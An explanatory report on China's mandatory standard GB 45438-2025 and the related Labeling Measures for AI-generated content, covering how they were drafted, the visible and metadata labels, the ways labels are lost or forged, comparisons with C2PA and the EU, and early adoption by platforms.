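# GB 45438-2025: China's mandatory standard for labeling AI-generated content

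## How the standard was drafted, 2022 to March 2025

GB 45438-2025, "Cybersecurity technology: Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence", is China's mandatory standard for labeling AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it on 28 February 2025, and it took effect on 1 September 2025. It applies to organizations and people who offer AI content generation to the public, including through a programming interface ("generation providers"), and to online services where users publish and spread content ("distribution platforms").

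The standard covers two kinds of label. An explicit label is one that users can plainly see or hear, such as the words "AI-generated" in the corner of a picture. An implicit label is stored in the file's data, where users do not readily notice it. The only implicit label that companies must add is the metadata label, a short record in the descriptive data stored with the content. They may also add a digital watermark, a signal hidden in the image, sound or video itself.

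A companion document, the Labeling Measures, specifies who must label AI-generated content and when. Four agencies signed it on 7 March 2025 and published it a week later. They were the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of public security and of industry and information technology. The Measures took effect on the same day as the standard.

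### Mandatory standards and the bodies behind them

"GB" stands for *guobiao*, "national standard". The prefix GB marks a mandatory standard, and GB/T marks a recommended one. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter page *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a mandatory standard has almost as much authority as law, and compliance staff may find it more useful than the law because it answers technical questions. Article 11 of the Labeling Measures explicitly requires service providers to comply with mandatory national standards when they label content.

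Two months after the labeling standard, the same two agencies issued GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025). It covers the security of training data and models and, unlike the labeling standard, is only a recommendation.

CAC is China's internet regulator and the lead author of the Labeling Measures. TC260 is the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. Its secretariat also publishes practice guides, which are non-binding documents that explain how to carry out a rule or standard. A draft guide from January 2026, TC260's *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), gives an idea of who takes part in this work. Its drafters include state research institutes, banks, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Kuaishou and Xiaomi.

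It is unclear how much of GB 45438-2025 TC260 wrote. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, in *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted standard on labeling method*, reports that TC260 opened the public consultation in September 2024 and adopted the standard on 14 March 2025. The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025), also credits TC260 and the market regulator with finalizing it. But the cover of the standard itself, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the earlier date of 28 February and does not mention TC260. The foreword names the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, CAC's Communist Party name, as the body that proposed and manages the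 standard.

In GB/T 45654-2025, TC260 fills both of those roles, and the foreword lists the organizations that drafted the standard, including Zhejiang University and the national computer emergency response center. The labeling standard has no such list. TC260 ran the consultation, but the published document does not identify which institutes or companies wrote the text.

### The deep synthesis provisions

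China's labeling duties predate the standard. In a February 2026 article, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe, head of CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau, traced them to 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. Fuller duties came with the provisions on "deep synthesis", the official Chinese term for using deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to create text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. CAC published a draft in January 2022, which Creemers (2022) translated into English in *Translation*. The final version took effect on 10 January 2023.

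Three articles of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, set labeling rules that preceded the standard. Article 16, the precursor of the implicit label, requires providers to use technical means to mark everything their users produce or edit, without interfering with use, and to keep logs. Article 17, the precursor of the explicit label, requires providers to put a conspicuous label in a reasonable position where a service might confuse or mislead the public. It lists chatbots and writing tools that simulate people, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, immersive scenes, and any other service that generates or significantly alters content. Providers of services outside this list need only offer a labeling function and tell users about it. Article 18 forbids anyone to use technical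 means to delete, alter or conceal the labels.

The provisions gave companies little guidance on how to comply. They set no wording, size or duration for the visible label and no format for the hidden mark, so a platform that received a file from someone else's AI service had no agreed place to look for the mark. The scope was also uncertain, since the last item in Article 17 could cover nearly anything. *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that companies often regarded these rules as high-level principles. Geopolitechs attributes the later decision to issue a mandatory standard to regulators' awareness of the industry's frustration with vague rules.

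### The 2023 practice guide

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and extended the labeling duties to providers of generative AI services, which increased the need for detail. TC260 had already published a draft practice guide on labeling on 8 August. It gave the public until 11 August to comment, according to Akin's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), and published the final guide on 25 August.

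The draft required a line such as "AI-generated" to stay on display wherever AI content appeared. The line had to sit in a corner of the screen and either fill at least 0.3% of the screen or be at least 20 pixels tall. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2023), the final guide kept both figures as the minimum for images and video. Both minimums were small. In a video frame 1,080 pixels high, 20 pixels is less than 2% of the height, and the share shrinks as resolution rises. The 2025 standard replaced the fixed pixel height with 5% of the shortest side, or 54 pixels in the same frame.

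On hidden marks the 2023 guide asked for much more than the 2025 standard does. For images, video and audio it called for a digital watermark that carried at least the provider's name, and it set a test for each medium:

- For images, any area that covered more than 50% of the picture and measured at least 384×384 pixels had to contain the full watermark.
- For video, any continuous 5 seconds had to contain it.
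- For audio, any continuous 10 seconds had to contain it.

These tests covered cropping and cutting. The whole mark was supposed to remain when someone cropped an AI image to a little over half its area or took a short clip from a long video. Some crops of small images could fall outside the test because of the pixel floor. A 384×384 square is about 56% of the area of a 512×512 image, so a crop to just over half could fall below the floor. The tests also applied to the service's original output. As Inside Privacy summarized them, they set no threshold for a copy that an app had compressed or a user had filmed from a screen, which are common ways watermarks get damaged.

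Providers also had to have an interface or tool that could extract the watermark, and to write a metadata record into each file with three entries: the provider, the time and a content number. This record was the first version of the metadata label. It described only the file's origin, because the guide applied only to providers of generative AI services, not to distribution platforms. The guide was not binding, so a provider that ignored the watermark tests broke no rule. Inside Privacy advised companies planning to enter the Chinese market to take the guide into account during development, but noted that nobody yet knew how the authorities would enforce labeling.

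### The draft of September 2024

On 14 September 2024, CAC released drafts of the Labeling Measures and the mandatory standard. Comments closed on 14 October for the Measures and on 13 November for the standard. The drafts came amid reports of AI-enabled crime. Sixth Tone's *China Proposes Mandatory Labeling of AI-Generated Content* cited figures from the Chinese startup RealAI, which put losses to AI-enabled embezzlement at over 185 million yuan (about $26 million) in the first five months of 2024, compared with 16.7 million in all of 2023. In September 2024, according to Conventus Law, state television also reported on criminals who used face swapping to forge indecent photographs and blackmail the people in them.

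The package changed the 2023 approach in two major ways. It extended the rules to distribution platforms, which would have to check incoming files for a metadata label and show users a notice. It also dropped the watermark requirement. The draft Measures only encouraged watermarks, which left the metadata label as the only compulsory hidden mark. According to Conventus Law's summary, the draft standard already had the main parts of the final one, including the required wording of text labels and five items of metadata. One of those items classified AI generation as certain, possible or suspected.

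Reactions to the draft centered on what counted as AI-generated content. Ma Ce, an internet lawyer, told Sixth Tone that the draft did not clearly define which content needed a label, and that creators and platforms would find it technically hard to add metadata correctly. SESEC, a European standardization project in China, reported that the European Union Chamber of Commerce had collected similar comments from its member companies. The companies asked how to label a work that is partly AI-generated and partly original, and when to record content as definite, possible or suspected AI-generated content.

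The final documents answer the second question better than the first. Platforms must classify content as AI-generated if it has a metadata label, possibly AI-generated if the user declares it, and suspected if the platform detects traces of AI generation. (The draft Measures already contained this scheme, so the companies may have been asking for more than they got.) The final standard does not address mixed works. It defines AI-generated content as information generated or synthesized with AI technology and sets no minimum share, so it leaves unclear whether a photograph counts if the photographer used AI to replace part of the sky.

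The standard reduces an older doubt about which content needs a visible label. Conventus Law had read the deep synthesis provisions as probably not requiring one for pictures without faces or sounds other than human voices. An appendix to the final standard lists text-to-image tools and music generators among the typical services that need one if the public might be confused or misled. The appendix is informative, not binding, but a company would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading.

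### From the draft to the final text

Most of the visible changes between September 2024 and March 2025 are in the Labeling Measures:

- **Research and internal use.** The draft exempted organizations that develop or use the technology without offering a service to the public in China, as CMS's *China proposes new regulations on AI-generated content labelling* explains. The final text has no such sentence and defines its scope by reference to the three earlier regulations. The practical difference is probably small, because the standard itself defines a generation provider as one that serves the public.
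- **App stores.** Norton Rose Fulbright described a draft duty to verify that an app had its labeling function in place before release. In the final version the store asks whether the app offers AI generation and, if so, checks the developer's materials on labeling. This is closer to a review of paperwork.
- **Stated purpose.** A Xinhua report on the draft, China Daily's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024), gave protecting national security as one of its aims. Article 1 of the final Measures speaks of the healthy development of AI, citizens' rights and the public interest, and leaves national security out.
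- **Timing.** CMS expected the draft rules to take effect in 2024. The final ones allowed companies about six months to prepare.

CAC explained its choices in a set of questions and answers, which Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reproduces with the Measures. A CAC official said the agencies did not make watermarks in media files or hidden labels in text compulsory because these were still technically difficult or could raise companies' costs, and that the agencies looked for cheaper methods. The official also said that several rounds of technical trials came before the Measures and that experience from pilots helped to set the length of the transition. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, added that the drafters had thought especially hard about what a platform should have to do when a user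 uploads AI content without the required label.

Yu's February 2026 article, the fullest account of the drafting, comes from the regulator itself. He wrote that specialists in law, technology and standards contributed throughout, and that several leading internet platforms took part extensively in pilot tests. He claimed that the pilots made the rules considerably more practicable, but did not say which platforms took part, what they tested or what the results were.

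His remarks about cost are easier to check, because they match the text. Yu said that a metadata label recording every platform a file had passed through would make tracing easier but would cost more to transmit, store and process, so the system keeps only the last platform's details. Platforms also do not have to run detection software on everything users upload, and instead rely on users' declarations and any traces of AI generation they find. Both decisions favored smaller companies, which in Yu's view could not have managed a system built on watermarks. The decisions also made the system depend heavily on generation providers labeling content at the source and on users declaring it honestly.

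### Who must do what

The Labeling Measures set no fines and leave penalties to existing laws and regulations, according to the English text in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

| Who | Main duties | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Generation providers | Add explicit labels where content might confuse or mislead the public, and keep them in files that users download, copy or export | 4 |
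| | Add a metadata label to generated files | 5 |
| | Explain labeling in the user agreement; supply a copy without an explicit label only at a user's request, after setting out the user's duties, and keep logs for at least six months | 8, 9 |
| | Submit labeling materials when filing algorithms or undergoing security assessments | 12 |
| Distribution platforms | Check files for a metadata label; show a notice that content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated; add the platform's own details to the metadata; give users a way to declare and label AI content | 6 |
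| App stores | Ask whether an app offers AI generation and, if it does, check its labeling materials | 7 |
| Users | Declare AI-generated content when publishing it, and use the platform's labeling function | 10 |
| Everyone | Refrain from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and from providing tools or services for doing so | 10 |

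## Labels that people can see or hear

The Labeling Measures call for "prominent" labels, and clause 5 of the standard sets out how they should look or sound. The clause has separate rules for text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes, and the screens where people use chatbots and similar services.

### Wording, position and size

A worded label must name the technology, as either "人工智能" (artificial intelligence) or "AI", and the method, as "生成" (generated), "合成" (synthesized) or both. "AI生成" is enough, though some of the standard's examples use the longer "人工智能生成合成".

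Only text and audio may use something other than a worded label. Audio may carry a short rhythm, and text may carry a corner mark, which is the letters "AI" set beside the text much like a trademark sign.

| Content | Form | Position | Size, duration and clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Worded label or "AI" corner mark | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Clear typeface and color; no minimum size |
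| Images | Worded label | Edge or corner | Lettering at least 5% of the shortest side in height; clear typeface |
| Audio | Spoken label or rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed; clear rhythm |
| Video | Worded label | Edge or corner of the opening frame; further labels in the middle or at the end are optional | Lettering at least 5% of the shortest side in height; at least 2 seconds at normal playback speed; clear typeface |
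| Virtual scenes | Worded label | Edge or corner of the opening view; later labels are optional | Lettering at least 5% of the shortest side in height; no minimum duration; clear typeface |
| Chat and other interactive interfaces | Worded label | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the interface | Continuous display; clear typeface and color; no minimum size |

For images, video and virtual scenes, the standard mentions the label's typeface but not its color, and it has no rule on transparency. A pale or see-through label of the right height may therefore comply with the standard's wording, although the Measures' requirement that labels be "prominent" would be a reason to reject it.

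### The 5% rule and two misreadings

In a portrait phone video of 1080×1920 pixels, the shortest side is 1,080 pixels, so the label's text must be at least 54 pixels high. The same minimum applies if the video is landscape. For a picture that is not rectangular, the provider measures the shortest side of the rectangle that encloses it.

This is a modest size. Chinese characters are about as wide as they are tall, so "AI生成" at 54 pixels would take up roughly 15% of the portrait frame's width and 0.4% of its area. On a phone that shows the picture 7 centimeters wide, the characters would be 3.5 millimeters high. In a landscape video watched on the same phone held upright, they would be about 2 millimeters high.

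Some commentators have misread the rule. Xiong's *The Label Mandate* gives the minimum as 5% of the image height rather than the shorter side. The result is the same for a landscape video, but for the portrait video above it would be 96 pixels instead of 54. The Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) refers to a required width for the watermark, but the standard sets only a height. Zhang's *China enforces AI labeling rules as deepfakes proliferate* correctly gives the shorter side and the two-second minimum for video.

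The standard requires a video label only in the opening frame and for at least two seconds. Xiong also errs in writing that the label must stay visible or reappear throughout. The mistake is understandable because the 2023 draft practice guide called for continuous display, as Akin reported, and the 2025 standard still does for chat interfaces. Article 4 of the Labeling Measures also requires a second notice in a suitable place around the video player, but that notice is part of the page, so it is lost when the video file is copied elsewhere.

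### Labels for the ear

The standard puts normal speaking speed at about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. At that rate, the eight-character "人工智能生成合成" takes three to four seconds to say, and "AI生成" takes about half as long.

The alternative is a rhythm of short-long, then short-short, which is Morse code for "A" and "I". Without the pause between the two letters, the same four sounds spell "L". The English translation by Geopolitechs leaves the pause out, so a foreign company relying on that translation could use the wrong rhythm. The standard sets no pitch, volume or length for the sounds.

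A label at the start plays before the generated audio, and a label at the end plays after it. For voice assistants, automated customer service and spoken navigation, "start" and "end" refer to each round of interaction, so a navigation app that relied on sound alone might have to label every instruction. Article 4 of the Measures lets providers put a prominent notice on the interface instead, but this doesn't help a customer-service line that people reach by telephone.

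### When content needs an explicit label

Under Article 4, content needs an explicit label only when a service might confuse or mislead the public, a condition kept from Article 17 of the deep synthesis provisions. This condition does not apply to the metadata label. OCPL points out that the rules do not clearly define confusion.

Appendix B of the standard repeats the condition, so its list of typical services does not settle which content needs a label. A realistic generated picture of a flood plainly needs one, but a generated wallpaper pattern arguably does not. The provider has to decide first and a regulator may later disagree, so labeling everything is safer.

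Some sectors have additional rules. Since 1 September 2026, every episode of an AI-made micro-drama (a serial with very short episodes) has needed a notice in a conspicuous place, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). As the agency summarizes it, the rule applies whether or not viewers might be confused.

### Exported files and unlabeled copies

A chatbot can meet the standard inside its own app with a line of text at the bottom of the screen. But if a provider lets users download, copy or export content, Article 4 of the Labeling Measures requires it to make sure the file itself contains a compliant explicit label. An image generator that shows its notice beside a picture must also put one in the picture that the user saves.

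Under the Article 9 exception, a provider may choose to give users a copy without the explicit label if they ask for one. The provider must first set out the user's duties in the user agreement, and must keep logs that include information about the recipient for at least six months. The metadata label stays in the file. In its published questions and answers, CAC said that the exception responds to public concerns and industry needs, and that users must declare the content as AI-generated and add an explicit label before they publish it.

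OCPL gives the example of an artist who is willing to disclose the use of AI but does not want a large watermark across the work. It also finds that two ByteDance services handle the exception differently. Dramart, a service for AI-made short videos, directs users to an unlabeled option and explains the legal requirements. Dreamina, an image and video generator, puts watermarks on free users' output and gives paying subscribers unmarked copies. The Measures neither require nor forbid charging for unmarked copies.

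The exception leaves the user responsible for the visible label. The log may help authorities find someone who breaks the rule, but it doesn't help people who have already seen the unlabeled video. A provider may also delete the log after six months, so there could be no record of who requested a video that first appears online in the seventh month.

### Where labels get lost

Labels can also disappear when every provider complies. The following cases are inferences from the text of the rules, not documented incidents.

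If a one-minute video has its label only in the first two seconds, a 20-second clip cut from the middle has no label. Article 10 of the Measures forbids "malicious" deletion, but a person who shares a highlight may have no such intent. That person would still have to declare the clip as AI-generated when posting it, so the warning would depend on their honesty or on the platform detecting that the clip is AI-generated.

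Cropping causes a similar problem. The standard places labels at the edge or corner, the parts that cropping removes first, although Xiong suggests that the 5% minimum keeps people from easily cropping labels out. To turn a 1080×1920 video into a square, an editing app would typically cut 420 pixels from the top and 420 from the bottom, which would remove a 54-pixel label in the bottom corner.

Labels on text are even easier to lose. A long article may carry its only label after the last line, so a reader who copies a paragraph from the middle leaves the label behind. The export duty mentions copying, but it requires the label in "the file", and it is unclear whether text on a clipboard counts as a file. The duty also seems unlikely to apply when a user selects a few sentences by hand instead of pressing the provider's copy button.

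The wording rule is also a problem for labels in other languages. It accepts "AI" in Latin letters, but the second element has to be "生成" or "合成". Read literally, the rule excludes the English label "AI-generated", and the standard gives no equivalent in any other language. A provider with foreign users could add a translation beside the Chinese, since the standard doesn't forbid it. For text, the "AI" corner mark avoids the problem.

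### CAC's case for light labels

CAC designed the labels to be low-cost and unobtrusive. Its questions and answers list the text symbol and the audio rhythm among the low-cost methods. In his article, translated by Geopolitechs, CAC bureau head Yu Yonghe argued that text and audio carry less information than images and video, so a label interrupts reading or listening more easily. He compared the corner mark to the "TM" sign and to the "CCC" mark on products that have passed China's compulsory certification. He also said that some recordings are too short for a spoken label. Zou Xiaoxiang of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies wrote in September 2025 that the rules aim to interfere as little as possible with users and creators.

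The argument about cost is plausible. A two-letter mark costs almost nothing to add, and a label that covered a whole film would annoy viewers and put off paying customers. But labels this slight are also easy to lose. Yu counts it as an advantage that the corner mark barely interferes with later editing, yet an editor can also delete two letters without noticing. Most people have seen a trademark sign, but a listener who does not know Morse code hears the rhythm as only four beeps, and neither Yu nor CAC offered evidence that listeners understand it.

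Yu cited a survey of internet users that TC260's secretariat conducted one month after the rules took effect. 76.4% of respondents said they had clearly noticed more labels on social media, news sites and video platforms, and 60% said the labels alerted them effectively and helped them identify AI-generated content. These figures reflect respondents' opinions and don't measure whether they could spot a label or explain it. Yu gave no sample size and did not say how the secretariat chose the respondents.

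Critics in 2026 focused on labels that were too small. In September, *Legal Daily* reported on AI-made advertisements that imitated television news to sell health products, often to older people. Wang Jun, a lawyer, told the newspaper that no detailed rule fixed the size or position of labels and that sellers often got by with tiny text in a corner. In fact, the standard fixes both for AI-generated video. But Wang has a point about the notices that platforms place around users' posts, because neither the Measures nor the standard sets a minimum size for them. Another lawyer in the article, Li Dawei, called tiny corner text a typical violation, though only the size breaks the rules, since the standard itself puts labels in corners.

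A label of the right size may still not protect people. Zhang Limei (2026), in *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？*, a commentary for *Workers' Daily*, described a wave of videos, labeled as AI-generated, in which boys named "Xiao Hai" wept about poverty and single-parent homes. Older viewers bought goods to help the boys, and at least one took a train alone to visit. Zhang wrote that some of the target viewers missed the small text and others did not fully understand it. Larger lettering would help only the first group. Zhang argued that the label in these cases served more as cover for fraud, so platforms should verify who runs such accounts and whether the labeled content is true.

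## The metadata label and how well it lasts

Unlike the visible labels, the metadata label is meant to be read by software. It lets a platform recognize an AI-generated file even if the person who uploads it doesn't disclose its origin, and it records which company generated the content. Clause 6 of the standard lists what the label must contain, Appendix E sets its format, and Appendix F gives examples.

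### The "AIGC" string

A provider must add a field to the file's metadata with "AIGC", short for AI-generated content, in its name or keyword. The field holds one line of text in JSON, a common format for structured data. Appendix E of the State Administration for Market Regulation's published text sets the names and layout of the fields. For an image from an invented provider with the code GEN-A, the string would look like this when the provider first writes it:

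```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"GEN-A","ProduceID":"A-1001","ReservedCode1":"","ContentPropagator":"GEN-A","PropagateID":"A-1001","ReservedCode2":""}}
```

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | "1" for AI-generated, "2" for possibly AI-generated, "3" for suspected |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the generation provider |
| ProduceID | The provider's unique number for the content |
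| ReservedCode1 | Optional security information from the provider |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the distribution platform |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the content |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security information from the platform |

Clause 6 requires five of these items. The two reserved fields are part of the format, but companies only "may" store security information in them, so they can apparently leave the fields empty.

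The values should consist "mainly" of 92 single-byte characters, which are the letters, digits and punctuation of an English keyboard except the space, quotation mark and backslash. A provider that needs a quotation mark puts a backslash in front of it. Chinese characters are outside the set because they take more than one byte. The word "mainly" may allow a company's Chinese name, but a code is safer. Developers should copy the pattern from the Chinese original, because the English translation by Geopolitechs has stray spaces in the string and omits the backslash from the rule on quotation marks.

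Compliance advice from the law firm DS Avocats lists the creator, a model ID and a timestamp as mandatory fields, but the standard has no field for the model or the time of generation. The 2023 practice guide did call for the time, which may explain part of the confusion. A provider could build a date into its content number, since the number only has to be unique. Clause 6.2 permits watermarks but doesn't set a format or give any other detail.

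### One image on two platforms

Suppose that provider A generates an image. When A first writes the label, it enters its own code and content number twice, once in the producer fields and once in the distribution fields. A user then posts the image on platform B. B finds the label, shows a notice beside the post and puts its own details in the distribution fields. Later someone saves the image from B, with its label intact, and posts it on platform C. With invented codes, the label changes like this:

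| Stage | ContentProducer | ProduceID | ContentPropagator | PropagateID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generates the image | GEN-A | A-1001 | GEN-A | A-1001 |
| A user posts it on B | GEN-A | A-1001 | PLAT-B | B-2002 |
| Another user posts it on C | GEN-A | A-1001 | PLAT-C | C-3003 |

C's entries replace B's. This isn't explicit in the standard, but the standard allows only one metadata label per file, and the label has room for only one platform. This also fits CAC bureau head Yu Yonghe's statement that the label keeps only the last platform's details.

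The design makes it easier to find the source of an image than the route it took. If police find a fake image on C, they can identify A and C from the file but not B, even if the image first spread on B. The label doesn't include the name of the user who made the image, so the police would have to ask A to look up the content number in its records. Article 12 of the Labeling Measures, in the text that Geopolitechs reproduces, requires service providers to share more labeling information to help fight crime. That could supply some of the missing information, but the article does not specify what they should share or how.

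### Confirmed, possible and suspected

The three Label values match the three findings a platform can make under Article 6 of the Measures. A generation provider writes "1" because it knows its own system made the file. For files that arrive without a label, a platform writes "2" if the user declares AI use and "3" if only the platform's own checks point to it.

The values therefore record the source of the evidence, which does not always reflect its strength. For example, if a picture has "AI生成" plainly visible in the corner but no metadata, the platform can only class it as "suspected" unless the user declares it, although the visible label leaves little doubt.

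The rules also leave two cases open. One is a file that already has a "2" or a "3" when it reaches a second platform. Article 6 covers files whose metadata clearly identifies them as AI-generated and files with no metadata label, and this file is neither. Keeping the value and showing the matching notice would be sensible. The other is a file from an unknown source. Clause 6 requires every label to include the generation provider's name or code and content number, but a platform that only suspects AI generation may not know which service made the file. Appendix E sets no value for an unknown producer.

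### TC260's practice guides

The standard specifies what the label contains but not where to put it in a JPEG or a PDF. TC260 left that to practice guides. Li (2025), of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, counts seven guides that support the standard.

TC260 adopted the first on 14 March 2025, the day CAC published the Labeling Measures. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*, it sets rules for the codes that identify generation providers and distribution platforms in the metadata. Platforms and investigators need shared rules to tell which company a code refers to.

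The other six cover one subject each: text files, image files, audio files, video files, metadata security and detection, according to MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025). TC260 consulted on drafts from 24 June to 6 July and adopted the final versions on 28 August, four days before the labeling rules took effect. Companies could prepare from the drafts but had almost no time to adjust to any late changes.

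The image guide supplies a lot of detail that the standard left out. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*, the general method uses XMP, an existing standard for embedding metadata in files. The guide explains where to put the XMP data in JPEG, PNG, TIFF, WebP, GIF and HEIF files, and includes sample Python code. It also offers alternatives, such as the user-comment field in EXIF, the metadata that cameras write. These alternatives may suit older software, but they make checking harder because a platform that looked only in the XMP data would miss a label in the comment field.

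Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opened consultation on Guidelines on Identification Methods* reports that, for text, the draft guide covered document formats such as PDF and OOXML, the format of Word files. The metadata label can therefore be included when a chatbot exports a report as a file. When a user copies an answer into a social media post, only the characters are copied, without any file metadata. A hidden label would have to be in the wording or the characters themselves, which CAC chose not to require.

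The detection guide covers content that reaches platforms without a label. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content* reports that the draft gave recommendations for designing, developing, using and testing detection systems for text, images, audio and video. The draft's main purpose was to help platforms identify "suspected" content. Platforms still do not have to run detection.

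### How files lose the label

Metadata is stored in the same file as the picture or sound, but separately from it. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen into a new file, so the new file lacks the AIGC string. The string is also lost when someone films a screen or records a song through a microphone. Conversion is less predictable. When turning a PNG into a JPEG, some programs copy the metadata, but others drop it or keep only the fields they support.

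None of this takes skill or bad intent, so the ban on "malicious" deletion hardly applies. Once the label is gone, the platform has to rely on the user's declaration, a visible label if one remains, or detection. Even if one of these works, the platform writes a new label with "2" or "3", and A's content number, the most useful item for tracing, is lost unless someone finds the original file.

It is hard to tell how often files lose their metadata labels. Yu's article, as translated by Geopolitechs, reports how many labels major companies have added, but not how many remain after users share the files. A simple test would be to post labeled files on the main platforms, save them, convert them, post them again and count the remaining labels at each step.

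### Changed and forged labels

An AIGC string is ordinary text, so anyone with suitable software can change it or write a new one. A forger could attribute an image to the wrong company or add a label to a genuine photograph. A platform that followed Article 6 would then tell its users that the photograph was AI-generated, which could discredit real evidence. The ban on forgery does not help a platform recognize a forged label.

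CAC said in its published questions and answers that companies could use the standard's reserved fields to record whether a label was intact and whether it still matched the content. Appendix F.4 gives an example in which a provider uses a hash algorithm to "digitally sign" the metadata and stores the result in ReservedCode1.

The example in Appendix F.4 has too little detail to follow. It names no algorithm, key or certificate and gives no way to verify the result. A hash function turns data into a short code that changes if the data changes. A hash alone doesn't protect against forgery, because a forger can edit the label and calculate a new code. A digital signature solves this because the signer creates it with a secret key, and others check it with a public key. They also need proof, usually a certificate, that the public key belongs to the company. The example's 40-character value is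 as long as a plain hash from the older SHA-1 function and much shorter than most digital signatures.

The signature in the example covers the metadata, with no mention of the picture. Even a sound signature of this kind could remain valid if someone moved the whole label to a different picture. If the signature covered every field, platform B would invalidate it by entering its own details, as the rules require.

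According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata*, TC260's August guide on metadata security describes how to sign and verify labels and how to tie a label to its content with either a hash or a content fingerprint. It also defines a format called "SecurityData", which records the type and version of the protection and has optional fields for data the public can verify and data it cannot. The annexes give examples for JPEG, PNG and other files.

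The two ways of tying a label to its content, a hash and a fingerprint, have different weaknesses. A hash of the image data is exact, so it no longer matches after a platform compresses the picture. A fingerprint is looser and can tolerate small changes, but it may also match a picture that someone has slightly altered.

The larger weakness is that signing is optional. Article 6 requires platforms to check whether a file has a metadata label, but not whether the label is genuine. Since unsigned labels comply with the standard, a platform can't treat a missing signature as a sign of forgery, so a forger can leave the signature out. Signatures would give much better protection if CAC made them compulsory for the largest generation providers, because platforms could then distrust any unsigned label in those companies' names. A screenshot would still lose the label.

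### Why watermarks stayed optional

A digital watermark is part of the picture or sound, so a well-designed one can survive a screenshot or a conversion. Yu acknowledged that the industry widely regards watermarks as robust, but thought them too complex for many smaller platforms. CAC therefore chose a method of "moderate" difficulty and used the reserved fields and the security guide to let companies add whatever protection they could.

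This is a reasonable argument for the platforms. Any platform can look for text in a known format, but to read watermarks it would need a detector for each provider's method or a common method agreed on by all providers. A weak or badly tuned detector could also lead platforms to put AI notices on genuine photographs.

The argument is weaker for generation providers. A company that can run a large image or video model can probably add a watermark to its output, and the 2023 practice guide had already asked providers to do so. CAC could have kept that duty for large providers and required platforms to read only the metadata. Investigators would then have had the watermark as evidence when the metadata was gone, at no cost to small platforms. CAC's published explanation does not discuss this option.

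CAC may yet move in that direction. Yu listed watermarking, detection and the mutual recognition of hidden labels across platforms among the technical work still to come, along with labeling guides for AI agents and digital humans. An anonymous lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs in March 2025 thought the labels' effectiveness, compatibility and resistance to tampering could affect each party's responsibility. For example, if a label disappears between two platforms, it may be hard to show which was at fault.

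### Signed records and the European approach

The main international alternative comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose "Content Credentials" record a file's history in signed metadata. According to C2PA's 2026 guidance, a record can show the use of AI separately for each action, so one file can show that a person took a photograph and later edited it with AI. The Chinese label has a single value for the whole file, so it cannot show which actions used AI.

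C2PA's records are better evidence of who did what than the AIGC string, because signing is built into the system and later steps do not have to erase earlier ones. They share the string's main weakness, since signed metadata does not carry over to a screenshot either. They are also voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them, whereas every generation provider that serves the Chinese public must write the AIGC string.

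The Chinese label and C2PA use different vocabularies. The news-industry standards body IPTC maintains a metadata property that identifies AI-generated images and video. Meta, Apple, Google and others use it, and C2PA has adopted it, according to IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements*. IPTC also pointed out that there is no globally recognized system for numbering individual pieces of content. An international provider may therefore want to write both kinds of record into the same file. The Chinese standard doesn't specify whether a C2PA record would count as a second metadata label and so break the one-label rule. The rule probably forbids only a second AIGC string.

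Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial, but it leaves more of the method open than China's standard does. These duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content*. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June 2026 to help companies comply. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes the code's approach as "multi-layered", with digitally signed metadata as one layer.

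The advantage of China's approach is that every platform knows which string to look for. Companies that sign the European code have to do more, but platforms may have to recognize several kinds of mark. A provider that serves both markets and has signed the code could not rely on an unsigned AIGC string in Europe, and would still have to write that string to meet the Chinese standard.

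## Adoption and enforcement since September 2025

### What platforms and AI services introduced

Around 1 September 2025, Toutiao, Kuaishou, Bilibili, the audio platform Ximalaya and the social network Xiaohongshu (Rednote in English) published notices on how they would carry out the rules. Li, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, wrote that month that the companies were adding both kinds of label, checking files for existing labels and offering tools such as an "author's statement" for declaring AI use.

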